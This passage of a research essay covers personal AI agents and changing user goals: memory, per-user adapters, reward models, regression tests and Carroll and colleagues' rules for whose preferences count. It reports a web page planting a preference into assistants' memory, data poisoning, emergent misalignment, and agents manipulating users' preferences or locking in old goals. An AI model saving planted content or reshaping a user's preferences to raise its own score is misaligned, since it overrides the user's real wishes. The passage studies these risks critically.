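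Models also turned passing remarks into general traits. In a chat about an unrelated topic, such as organising a garage, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms, and the models saved a note about this in 78% to 100% of cases. Later answers on other subjects missed needed points slightly more often, but the increase was clear only for DeepSeek when Cahyono compared them with answers after the same chat without the remark. The evidence is stronger for preferences that users state outright.

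When a web page planted a preference for short answers without warnings, Gemini and DeepSeek saved it as the user's own every time. Gemini then left out a needed point in 93% of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in 84%. Haiku never saved the preference, Luna never saved the part about warnings, and neither model's answers were affected. This shows that a model can learn not to save such entries.

With a preference or trait in memory, answers missed a needed point 14 percentage points more often, mostly because they were shorter. Compared with other answers of the same length, they missed one only 3 points more often. Cahyono also did not show that these omissions would harm anyone. When a language model played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed whatever the memory contained, perhaps because the model already had the information the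 answers left out. Other models wrote and checked the questions, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects.

Two remedies helped to different degrees when the memory described an anxious user who liked short answers and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was an instruction not to omit anything important and to mention when details were missing. It reduced the share of answers that left something out without saying so to between 2% and 8%, but most of the missing content stayed missing. Gemini still left out a needed point in 58% of its answers, compared with 68% before. The second remedy had the models list what the user had to know, without looking at the user's profile, before writing a simple answer. Gemini's omission rate fell to 44%, and DeepSeek's fell from 47% to 19%.

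Ruth's agent could work in the same order, first establishing that the savings account has a withdrawal charge and then using her preference to decide how briefly to tell her. It could also store where each preference came from, as Cahyono recommends. If the agent saw from the record that Ruth asked for short answers while boarding a train, it would have a reason to limit the preference to when she is travelling, or to ask her whether it should apply to questions about money.

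## Retraining and fine-tuning an agent for one user

Ruth can edit a line in her agent's memory in seconds. Goals trained into a model's weights are harder to change, and they reflect what somebody wanted at the time of training. Suppose a provider had fine-tuned a copy of its model on the replies Ruth sent to invitations in the two years before her child was born. That copy would tend to accept a 7 p.m. call even if her written record contained nothing about evenings, and there would be no entry for her to correct.

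Some writers on AI call this static alignment and contrast it with dynamic alignment, in which a system follows whatever its user wants now. A statically aligned agent told to "do what Ruth wants" would pursue the particular things she wanted during training, such as evening meetings, even if she now wants something else. Static alignment suits limits that should hold whatever anyone asks for later, such as a refusal to help with fraud, but it works badly for preferences that can change, such as Ruth's about evening meetings. Dynamic alignment has drawbacks too, because the agent has to keep gathering evidence about her and decide which of her present wishes counts.

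An agent can stay aligned as its user's goals change, even if its weights stay fixed. Training can give a model the general habit of finding out what its user wants, and the details can be kept in a record the user can edit. The practical question is therefore which details about one person, if any, should be trained into the weights.

### When to change the weights

According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a model's weights are a good place to store knowledge that is stable, well tested and often used. The model can apply such knowledge without looking it up, and may extend it to new cases. But training spreads each lesson across many weights, so it is hard to give one lesson an expiry date, trace its source, or delete it.

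Style is a good candidate for training. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) gave each simulated user a separate set of trained weights and found that these captured style well, but when a user's history didn't contain a fact, the model confidently made one up. It is therefore better to train an agent on how Ruth writes to her director than on her nursery's closing time. *PRIME* (2025) found that a fine-tuned memory of the user generally predicted a person's responses better than a written one. It also found that giving the model the user's latest interactions often worked better than searching for similar ones.

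If Ruth can state a change in one sentence, such as "no calls after six", and the agent then follows it, editing the record is enough. Fine-tuning makes more sense when instructions have repeatedly failed, as they might with "write the way I do", and she expects the preference to last. Users of OpenAI's dots can't train the model, so they don't have this choice.

### Adapters for one person

Most experiments on per-user training use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model's weights form large tables of numbers. If W is one of these tables, LoRA uses

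W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. For a W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, which is a "rank" of 8, LoRA adjusts only 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

To train an adapter for Ruth, a developer collects past requests and what she wrote or chose in response. Training then changes A and B a little at a time so that the model becomes more likely to produce her responses. All users share the same original model, and the system loads Ruth's adapter when she uses the agent.

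Retraining the adapter every time Ruth's history grows takes a lot of computation. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a second network that generates the adapter directly from a user's new interactions. The network also keeps an 8.7-megabyte summary of the user, which it updates without reprocessing the old history. For a history of 20,000 tokens, retraining an adapter took more than 100 times as much computation as this kind of update. However, the network itself needs a lot of training. For product reviews, it was trained on the histories of almost 55,000 people.

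Other methods store what they learn about a user outside the model's weights. One uses a learned prefix, a short series of numerical vectors that the system places before each request. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reports that its prefixes beat the best per-user adapter by 7.2 percentage points in a test of how people tag films. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026), which stores a user's history in a similar numerical form, matched LoRA's accuracy with about 120 times fewer trainable numbers in a test of memory for long conversations. Deleting a prefix doesn't change the model, but Ruth couldn't read or correct one as she can a written note.

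### Reward models and steering

A personalised reward model learns to score possible actions as one user would. The usual training data are pairs of options from which the user has picked the better one. If the model gives option a the score R(a) and option b the score R(b), it predicts that the user will pick a with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the user's choices.

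One person seldom makes enough comparisons to train a whole reward model. A developer can instead train a few general scores on many people and learn only how much weight each user gives them. Xu and colleagues list such "reward vectors" among the ways to represent preferences. Suppose an agent scores flights out of 10 for cheapness and for time at home:

| Flight | Cheapness | Time at home | Score with Ruth's old weights (0.8 and 0.2) | Score with her new weights (0.3 and 0.7) |
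|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn flight with a night away | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Midday flight, back the same day | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 7.1 |

The agent can use these scores to choose among options it has already found. In that case, changing two numbers changes its choice, and changing them back restores the old one. It can also use the scores as a target for further training, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ruth's old weights would then become part of the model, and correcting them would take another round of training. In *PRIME*'s tests, training on comparisons also did worse than training directly on the user's past responses.

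*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) also steers the model, but word by word. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once from the request and the user's adapter alone, and once with relevant passages from the user's past added, and the system averages the two. If the adapter alone gives "Regards" a probability of 0.2 and the version with past emails gives it 0.6, the final probability is 0.4. In Kim and Kim's tests on scientific abstracts, averaging produced text closer to what the users had written than either version did alone. The second calculation roughly doubles the computation for each word, so the system skips it when it finds nothing relevant enough in the user's past.

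### Training on everything the user writes

In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes a "guardian angel", a model that imitates one person's personality, values and preferences and works on that person's behalf. It would first train on all the available text by the person, such as emails and chat logs. It would then train on each new piece of text as it arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation. When unsure, it would ask the person a question and train on the answer.

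Each round of training runs the text forwards through the model and then works backwards to adjust the weights. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so Branwen estimates that using a model with this training would cost more than three times as much as ordinary use. He suggests that designers aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month.

The proposal has no results yet. The prototype Branwen describes would start with about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages, which is far more than most people have. He points out that a record of daily life soon becomes uninformative, because people rarely do unusual things or examine their preferences in depth. For this reason, he strongly emphasizes asking questions.

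A model trained on ten years of Ruth's writing would imitate who she was over those years, and most of the text would come from before the birth. Training on new text as it arrives would make the model more like Ruth as she is now, but how quickly would depend on how strongly each new message changed the weights.

### Tests with changing users

Xie and colleagues directly tested what happens when preferences reverse. They created simulated users who liked or disliked each of four film genres. In the first batch of ratings, a user rated two films from each genre. In the second, the user either rated two new films from a genre, confirming or reversing the old preference, or didn't mention the genre. Randomly rated films from other genres served as noise. The model then had to predict whether the user would like films that weren't in the history.

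| Method | Preference confirmed | Preference reversed | Genre not mentioned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 59.9% | 50.3% | 55.2% |
| Adapter retrained on the whole history | 78.3% | 51.4% | 64.7% |
| Adapter produced before the change and then frozen | 99.3% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| WASP, updated after the second batch | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

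The frozen adapter had learned the user's old preferences almost perfectly, so when those preferences reversed, it was wrong 99% of the time, far more often than a model with no information about the user.

Retraining on the whole history brought accuracy only up to chance, probably because the history held two ratings for each side and the training didn't account for which came later. The result would be worse for Ruth, whose agent might have 200 accepted calls from before the birth and five refusals since. Retraining on all of them would mostly teach it to accept calls.

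WASP's perfect score calls for some caution, because Xie and colleagues had trained it on 96,000 sequences of the same kind. The score shows that a system can learn to replace old preferences while keeping the rest, when users state the new ones as plainly as a film rating. The test is also a poor guide to how well memory works, because the model given the whole history in its prompt was small, came from an older generation, and barely beat chance even on preferences that hadn't changed.

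Evidence from real people is less direct. Kim and Kim used scientific abstracts and product reviews, with 100 authors for each. They divided each person's history into an initial period and four later ones, updated the systems after each period's earlier texts, and tested them on its latest. The scores below measure how many words the output shared with what the person actually wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1:

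| Method | Abstracts, period 1 | Abstracts, period 4 | Reviews, period 1 | Reviews, period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.303 |
| Retrieval from all past texts | 0.301 | 0.296 | 0.274 | 0.278 |
| Adapter trained on the latest period | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| Adapter trained on all periods so far | 0.319 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.306 |
| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 0.324 |

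The adapter trained on everything got worse on abstracts with each period and ended up scoring below the untuned model. Xie and colleagues also found that retraining on an author's full history slightly reduced word overlap on abstracts. Retrieval did worst on reviews, probably because a person's review of a kettle doesn't help much in predicting how they would review a novel. SPRInG, which combines an adapter with retrieval, did best throughout.

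In these people's writing, Kim and Kim measured shifts in topic and vocabulary about twice as large as the ordinary variation within one person's work, and shifts in style about three to four times as large. But they acknowledge that a researcher who moves to a new topic hasn't necessarily changed her goals. Neither study includes an agent that takes actions, so neither shows whether fine-tuning would help with Ruth's evening calls.

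### Old preferences that survive retraining

The obvious remedy for a history full of old choices is to give them less weight. Xie and colleagues mention NS-DPO, a method that discounts outdated feedback. If a choice lost 10% of its weight each week, one from six months ago would count for about 6% as much as one from today (0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.06). Ruth's five refusals could then outweigh a long run of acceptances. But, like fading old entries in a memory, discounting would also reduce the weight of goals she seldom mentions, such as the house.

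Training an agent on a note that describes the change may not work. Branwen cites research on "negation neglect", in which models fail to learn negations from their training text. A model trained on the sentence "Ruth no longer takes evening calls" might link Ruth more strongly with evening calls. The same facts often have more effect in the prompt than in the training data. For a recent reversal, this favours a written instruction in the prompt, or training examples that show the new behaviour, such as a polite refusal of a 7 p.m. invitation, instead of describing it.

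Methods that prevent catastrophic forgetting can make the problem worse. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that repeated fine-tuning has damaged models' subject knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. A common countermeasure is replay, which mixes some old material into the new training. Branwen thinks that replay and larger models have largely solved forgetting, and that replay may add as little as 5% to the cost. Another countermeasure penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

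Both methods protect whatever the model learned before, which can include a stale goal. Replay should therefore use general material to preserve skills such as arithmetic and coding, and leave out examples of choices that Ruth has since reversed. SPRInG's replay store could have this weakness because it keeps the examples that the updated adapter predicts worst relative to the original model. Once the adapter has learned that Ruth refuses late calls, those examples might be her old acceptances, which the system could then retrieve as evidence of what she wants.

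### Too little data, and too much of this week's

One person's history is a small training set, so an adapter can fit chance details in it. When Kim and Kim raised the rank of an ordinary per-user adapter from 8 to 16 on a smaller group of authors, its score on abstracts fell from 0.318 to 0.245, well below the untuned model's 0.300. Overfitting is a likely explanation, since a larger adapter can memorise more, but training settings that suited rank 8 may also have worked badly at rank 16.

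An adapter trained for one user isn't always more accurate than a shared one. Xie and colleagues compared per-user adapters with a single adapter trained on many people, using three tasks: predicting which paper an author would cite, sorting news and tagging films. For typical users, the per-user adapters were more accurate on average, at 64.8% against 60.9%. For the users who differed most from the rest, they were slightly less accurate, at 59.6% against 60.5%, even though these users would seem to have the most to gain from private training.

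Data from other users can help fine-tune an agent for one user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) suggests meta-learning, which trains a model on many people so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes learning small, reusable pieces of an adapter from many users and combining them to fit each request. The risk is that everyone ends up with much the same agent. In Xie and colleagues' tests, one earlier method gave different users almost identical adapters, with a similarity of 0.998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

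Training an agent on a user's choices from a bad week can also do more lasting damage than saving them in a note. If Ruth refuses every invitation while she has flu and the agent trains on her refusals, it may go on declining meetings after she recovers. If the agent had nudged her into those choices, training on them would build its influence into the model.

WASP waits for evidence to accumulate before it updates. It compares how badly the personalised model and the original model predict the user's latest responses, and turns the difference into a surprise score u, which is positive when the personalised model does unusually badly. It then keeps a running total:

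new total = max(0, old total + u)

The system updates the adapter when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, weekly scores of 0.6, −0.8, 0.1 and −0.2 would never trigger an update, because the later scores cancel out the unusual first week. Scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 would trigger one in the third week. In Xie and colleagues' tests, however, a low threshold did slightly better than a high one, so they don't show that waiting helps. One possible reason is that writing samples contain few passing moods to filter out.

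Kim and Kim filter individual examples instead. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the user's response, and p₁ is the probability with the user's current adapter, each example gets the score

log(p₀/p₁) + log p₀

The first part of the score is high when the adapter makes the response less likely than it was before personalisation, which suggests that the user's habits have changed. The second part is low for garbled text that no model could predict. SPRInG trains only on the 30% of new examples with the highest scores. On abstracts, an adapter trained this way scored 0.324, compared with 0.300 for one trained on all the examples.

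Training on a random 30% of the examples scored 0.312, so half of that gain came from using less data. When Kim and Kim ranked examples by the second part alone, which has nothing to do with change, the score was 0.323. The filter therefore finds useful examples, but these tests don't show that it detects real changes in what a person wants. A new goal and a week of flu would both make Ruth's replies depart from her habits, so neither part could distinguish the two.

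### Changes outside the training topic

Training on a narrow topic can change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* cites research in which successfully correcting single facts damaged unrelated abilities. Emergent misalignment is a more worrying form, in which narrow training leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Branwen notes that fine-tuning a model only to be helpful may cause it. Personal training data could plausibly contribute to it, because they consist largely of an agent doing what it was told.

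Adapters limit how much of the model changes, but even a small adapter affects every answer the model gives, so the danger remains. The per-user experiments provide little evidence of how often it happens. Xie and colleagues, like Kim and Kim, judged their systems mainly by how well the output matched the user's own choices and writing, and a model could do well on that measure while becoming more likely to help with a scam. Kim and Kim also warn that someone could poison a user's data to plant preferences, and they leave safety filters to future systems.

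As precautions, developers can mix general and safety examples into the training, keep the adapter small, and leave decisions about payments and permissions to a separate check that the training can't alter. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* that developers should also repeat safety tests after every adaptation, because an agent that passed before an update may fail after it.

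### Testing an adjustment before relying on it

An agent's developer can check a new version against a fixed set of the user's own past cases, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. Qian and colleagues propose measuring the share of cases the agent used to get right and now gets wrong:

regression rate = cases passed before and failed after / cases passed before

If Ruth's old agent handled 36 of 40 cases correctly and the new one fails three of those 36, the new agent's failure rate on those cases is 8.3%. This estimate is rough because the set is small. Even if the new agent passed all 36, its true failure rate on such cases could be as high as 8% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

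After a goal change, some of the old answers are themselves wrong. An agent that correctly declined evening calls would fail every case in which Ruth had once accepted one. Before the test, she or the developer therefore needs to sort the cases as Xie and colleagues sorted film genres:

| Type of case | Example | What the new version should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Invitation for 7 p.m. | Decline, or ask her |
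| Confirmed | Morning meeting with her director | Accept, as before |
| Unrelated | Monthly transfer to savings | Leave it alone |
| Safety | Email asking for her bank details | Refuse |

The test cases should stay out of the training data, and some should be recent. Kim and Kim trained on earlier texts and tested on later ones, as did Xie and colleagues. A random sample of Ruth's history would consist mostly of old decisions, so it would favour the old agent. Xie and colleagues also checked for real personalisation by giving the system another person's history and seeing whether the right one produced better results. Ruth's agent could be tested the same way with a stranger's adapter. If it did equally well, her own adapter would have learned nothing about her.

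To judge qualities with no single right answer, such as tone, Ruth could compare drafts from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If the two versions were equally good, she would prefer the new one in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for that result. She would prefer it in at least 12 of 20 about 25% of the time. Branwen would make such comparisons routine. Several versions of the model would predict the user's answer to a question, and a new version would occasionally replace the one that predicted worst.

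A trial period can reveal problems that tests on past cases miss. For the first few weeks, the new version could propose replies to invitations while the old one, or Ruth, still decided. Qian and colleagues measure how long an agent takes to adapt by counting relevant cases until it begins an unbroken run of successes. If the required run is three and the new agent's results on late invitations are fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, it has adapted at the fourth case, because the correct refusal at the second was followed by a failure.

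Restoring an earlier version of the agent requires a saved copy of everything that affects its behaviour. If Ruth restored last month's adapter but kept the notes the new version had written, the agent might behave like neither version. The saved copy should therefore include the adapter, the exact underlying model, the instructions, the memory and the permissions. Restoring it wouldn't undo what the agent had done in the meantime, so Ruth would still have to contact the colleagues whose meetings the agent had declined.

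### When the underlying model changes

A LoRA adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. If the provider replaces the model, the adapter's dimensions may not match the new weights, and even if they do, the correction could have a different effect. WASP's compact summary of the user has the same problem because it only works with the network that produced it. Written instructions and memories carry over, although the new model may interpret them differently.

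Branwen suggests keeping a permanent, chronological log of a person's commands, statements, questions and answers, and training each new model on it. This makes the user less dependent on any one model. But the log also preserves every goal the person has dropped. When Xie and colleagues retrained an adapter on a whole history, it was right about reversed preferences only half the time. If Ruth's provider trained its next model this way, the evening calls could return a year after she had corrected them. So the log needs to record which goals she has given up, and the training has to leave out or relabel the old examples. It also has to leave out messages she has removed from memory, which could otherwise come back through the log.

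A change of model won't affect all users equally. Qian and colleagues compare a light user with someone whose agent has accumulated old notes and learned routines that depend on a particular tool. When the tool changes, the light user may see one failed request, while the other may find errors spreading through unrelated reports. They examined 15 public tests of AI agents and found none that applied the same change to users with different accumulated histories and measured how the effects spread. They mostly assume in their proposal that the model stays fixed, but the argument applies at least as strongly when the model changes, because a provider's average test results could improve while Ruth's agent got worse.

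She could test the new model on her own cases before switching, if the old one was still available for comparison. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, paying users could keep the old one for three months. Three months would be long enough to test invitations and emails, but a yearly task, such as renewing her insurance, might not come up until the old model was gone.

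## Which goals to serve when a person's earlier and later goals conflict

Because of a health problem, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change. The assistant understood both requests, and remembering them better wouldn't settle which one to follow.

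Ruth's case is easier than Alice's. Ruth never told her agent to keep accepting evening calls whatever she said later, so when she asks for her evenings back, no earlier instruction stands in the way. Alice expected to want a burger one day and asked the assistant in advance to ignore her if she requested one.

### A model in which the person can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's choices with a Markov decision process. In each situation the system picks an action, the world moves to a new situation, and a single fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the person change as well as the world. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

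M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations the world can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. Θ is the set of states the person can be in, and θ is one of those states. The reward function R_θ gives the score that a person in state θ would assign to a step. T gives the probability of each next situation and each next state of the person, given the current ones and the agent's action:

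T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

When Alice asks for a burger, the situation s includes the time and what is in her fridge, and the agent can order, refuse or suggest something else, among other actions. Ordering changes the situation, because she is no longer hungry, and it may also change θ by giving her a taste for burgers. Each θ can score any step, including steps that happen when Alice is in a different state, so on Monday she can have a view on what she should eat on Friday.

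θ covers moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods of learning a reward function from people's behaviour or ratings can't cleanly separate them. A change in θ is therefore not always a goal change.

A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. She scores each step as follows:

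| | The trainer nudges her | The trainer leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana's score | −100 | 10 |
| Energised Diana's score | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, tired Diana would score constant nudging at −300 and peace and quiet at 30, while energised Diana would score nudging at 300 and peace and quiet at −300. Their preferences are opposite, so the trainer can't follow both.

Carroll and colleagues argue that using a single reward function that treats tiredness as part of the situation doesn't remove the choice. If the function scores each step by how Diana feels at that step, it has already adopted one of the disputed answers. If it doesn't, it leaves open whose score counts.

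### Eight rules for whose score counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an agent. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score a person in state θ gives to step t, and θ₀ and θ_H are the person's states at the start and end. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the average. The last two columns show what the agent should do under each objective for Diana, who starts out tired and has at least three steps ahead of her, and for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one.

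| Objective | What the agent maximises | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Nudge | Leave him alone |
| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t) | Nudge | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Leave her alone | Encourage poetry |
| Natural shifts | Σ r(θ, t), with each θ weighted by its probability at step t if the agent did nothing | Leave her alone | Encourage poetry |
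| Constrained | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Leave her alone | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No single sum: every θ must do at least as well as if the agent did nothing | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |

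The real-time objective scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Three nudges earn −100 from tired Diana and then 100 twice from energised Diana, a total of 100, while leaving her alone earns 30. Adding these scores assumes that a point from tired Diana is worth the same as a point from energised Diana, which philosophers and economists dispute. The objective can also favour interfering with someone who always prefers to be left alone. For example, someone might have two states and prefer being left alone in both, by 5 points to 0 in one and 25 to 20 in the other. Interference moves her into the state with the higher scores. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the agent would interfere.

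People often understand their lives better later on, which is a reason to judge everything an agent does by its user's final views. But the agent can then succeed by changing those views. If Alice's assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well, it would soothe her, and she would be content at the end.

The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid this by scoring each step as the person would have scored it if the agent had never interfered. This allows for personal growth, but gives no credit for growth that the agent makes possible, such as what a student gains from a good tutor. It also fails Derek, who stays ambitious when left alone and so keeps voting for poetry. The objective is also hard to apply to a personal agent, because after two years nobody can say what Ruth would have wanted without the agent.

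Under the constrained objective, the agent may not alter the course of the person's preferences. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition. The myopic objective is less strict. It ignores the future, so the agent has no reason to change someone now for a higher score later. But one step can be enough to change a person. A myopic system would show a reader a misleading headline that pleases him today, even if it would disillusion him tomorrow. It would also order Alice's burger, and it couldn't plan for Ruth's house.

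Using a privileged objective means choosing one state of the person and always serving the goals she has in that state. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the result if the choice is right, but the approach provides no way to make that choice. A common suggestion is to choose the state she would be in if she were calm and well informed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that this standard is itself a preference about preferences, and that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

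Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is the last one in the table. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction from every state she could reach:

E[Σ r(θ, t)] under π ≥ E[Σ r(θ, t)] under inaction, for every θ in Θ

Among such policies, the agent picks one for which no alternative would be better for one state without being worse for another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's two possible future selves disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The agent may therefore encourage either career without deciding which self is right.

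The rule's weakness is that a single objection can block an action, so tired Diana's objection blocks every nudge. The rule also needs a clear definition of doing nothing, which is harder to give when an agent is already running someone's affairs. If Ruth's agent stops accepting evening calls, that may change nothing compared with a life without the agent, but it is a large intervention compared with the past two years.

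Carroll and colleagues argue that the scores alone can't show which rule is right. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would become a believer and want more if he did. His scores are identical to Diana's, with conspiracy theories in place of nudges. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike. Changing the scores wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because if today's Bob exaggerated his objection to protect himself, the believer could exaggerate his enthusiasm in reply.

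This argument is a reason to reject rules that use only numbers, but a personal agent usually has more information than that. It can tell exercise from conspiracy theories, and it may have a record of why Diana hired a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the two cases in principle, but they doubt that anyone could supply everything relevant in practice. But the agent can do better than a formula without knowing everything. Knowing that Diana asked for a trainer because she often feels too tired to start would already help a lot.

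### Serving the first goal for too long

The initial objective resembles a common way of building an agent, which is to learn what the user wants and then pursue it. It also seems safe, because if later changes in the person don't affect the score, the agent apparently has no reason to cause them.

Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows why it is wrong for an assistant to serve only a person's initial goals. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant that served the initial Derek would make him a poet and keep him at it, although he would now score every step at −10. However low that score were, the assistant would still be doing its job perfectly, because its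 job is to satisfy the initial Derek's goals.

The assistant fulfils Derek's earlier goal by turning him into someone who rejects it. Carroll and colleagues also give a numerical example of this, which they call slightly implausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the agent can get him to two only by making him anxious enough to aim for three. His score then rises from −1 to a perfect 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one, because he is more anxious and still misses his target.

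Carroll and colleagues think it acceptable to leave Derek alone, though they note that readers may object to such judgements. One reason to object is that Derek cared more about poetry than about happiness, so a comfortable life without poetry is a loss by his own standard. The example is better evidence that an agent shouldn't ignore Derek's later goals than that it should ignore his earlier ones.

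Serving the first goal can also prevent a person from changing, an effect the paper calls reward lock-in. In one example, a robot helps someone play a cooking game. The player initially cares about the score and delivering plates of soup, but not about handling onions. Doing a task makes the player enjoy it more, and handling a single onion raises the weight the player gives to that task from 0 to ½. A robot that served the player's initial goal would block the way to the onions, even when using one would help at that moment, because a player who came to like onions would deliver fewer plates.

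Ruth's agent could do something similar without blocking anything. If it treated her old career plan as the standard, it might fill her free evenings with networking events and never mention a part-time job. Asking her again every few months might not help, because if the agent has kept her in one situation, she may repeat that she wants to stay in it. A review therefore has to include some options that her recorded goals would rule out.

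### Earlier and later selves in philosophy

Parfit thought that the link between a person's earlier and later selves comes in degrees. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), he held that a person's identity consists in physical and psychological continuity, and that a past commitment binds less as the psychological connections weaken. On this view, Ruth's instructions from before the birth would lose some of their authority even if she never withdrew them, because each year she became a little less like the woman who gave them.

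A weaker connection can also be a reason to side with the earlier self, as another of Parfit's cases shows. *Parfit and the Russians* quotes the story of a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise not to revoke it, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells the rest of the story, in which his ideals do fade and he says he releases her from the promise. She believes that the man she promised no longer exists, and that the man in front of her therefore can't release her.

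The wife's position is much like that of Alice's assistant, because both have received contrary instructions from a person's earlier and later selves. But the Russian's promise also protects the peasants, who stand to lose their land, and he calls his future self corrupted. Alice's burger doesn't deprive anyone else, and she may have good reasons for changing her mind. If an agent generalised from the Russian to every user who revises a plan, it would treat people who had grown in ordinary ways as if their earlier selves had died.

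Some experiences change a person so much that it is hard to say which self should decide whether to have them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives the example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers time with his friends and his work at an evening club for disabled adults, but if he adopts, he expects to prefer being a parent. Under decision theory, he should choose what he most prefers, but his present and expected preferences favor different choices. An agent faces the same difficulty if Ruth, while pregnant, asks it to plan her next year. If it plans by her present preferences, it may fill the summer with evening calls that she may not want after the birth. If it plans by the preferences it expects her to have, it acts on wishes that she doesn't hold yet and may never hold.

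When a person's earlier and later goals conflict, the deeper preference behind them may not have changed. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety, perhaps because at both ages she prefers whatever gives her the most physical pleasure. Many conflicts between subsidiary goals similarly disappear once the agent knows what the goals are for. Conflicts between overarching goals may remain, though. Pettigrew doubts that any single preference underlies both the wish to stay childless and the later wish to be a parent.

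Another reply appeals to what people think of their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can endorse some of their desires and reject others. Alice, for example, may want the burger but wish she didn't. Franklin and colleagues call such higher-level wishes meta-preferences and think that any ethics of preference change needs them. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a user's faint wish to love opera would be a poor reason for an agent to cancel their football plans.

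Endorsement works well when it stays stable while desires change, but according to Pettigrew, it often doesn't. The person who adopts a child will probably come to prefer having a parent's preferences, just as he now prefers having his current ones. Pettigrew also asks why the higher-level wish should win. Alice could resolve the conflict between her two wishes by giving up burgers or by giving up her disapproval of them.

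Pettigrew prefers to count all the selves. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that he wrote his book on the subject after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child himself, and that he came to think of a person as a collective of selves with different values. The self whose turn it is to decide should use a weighted average of what past, present and future selves think of each outcome o:

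U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

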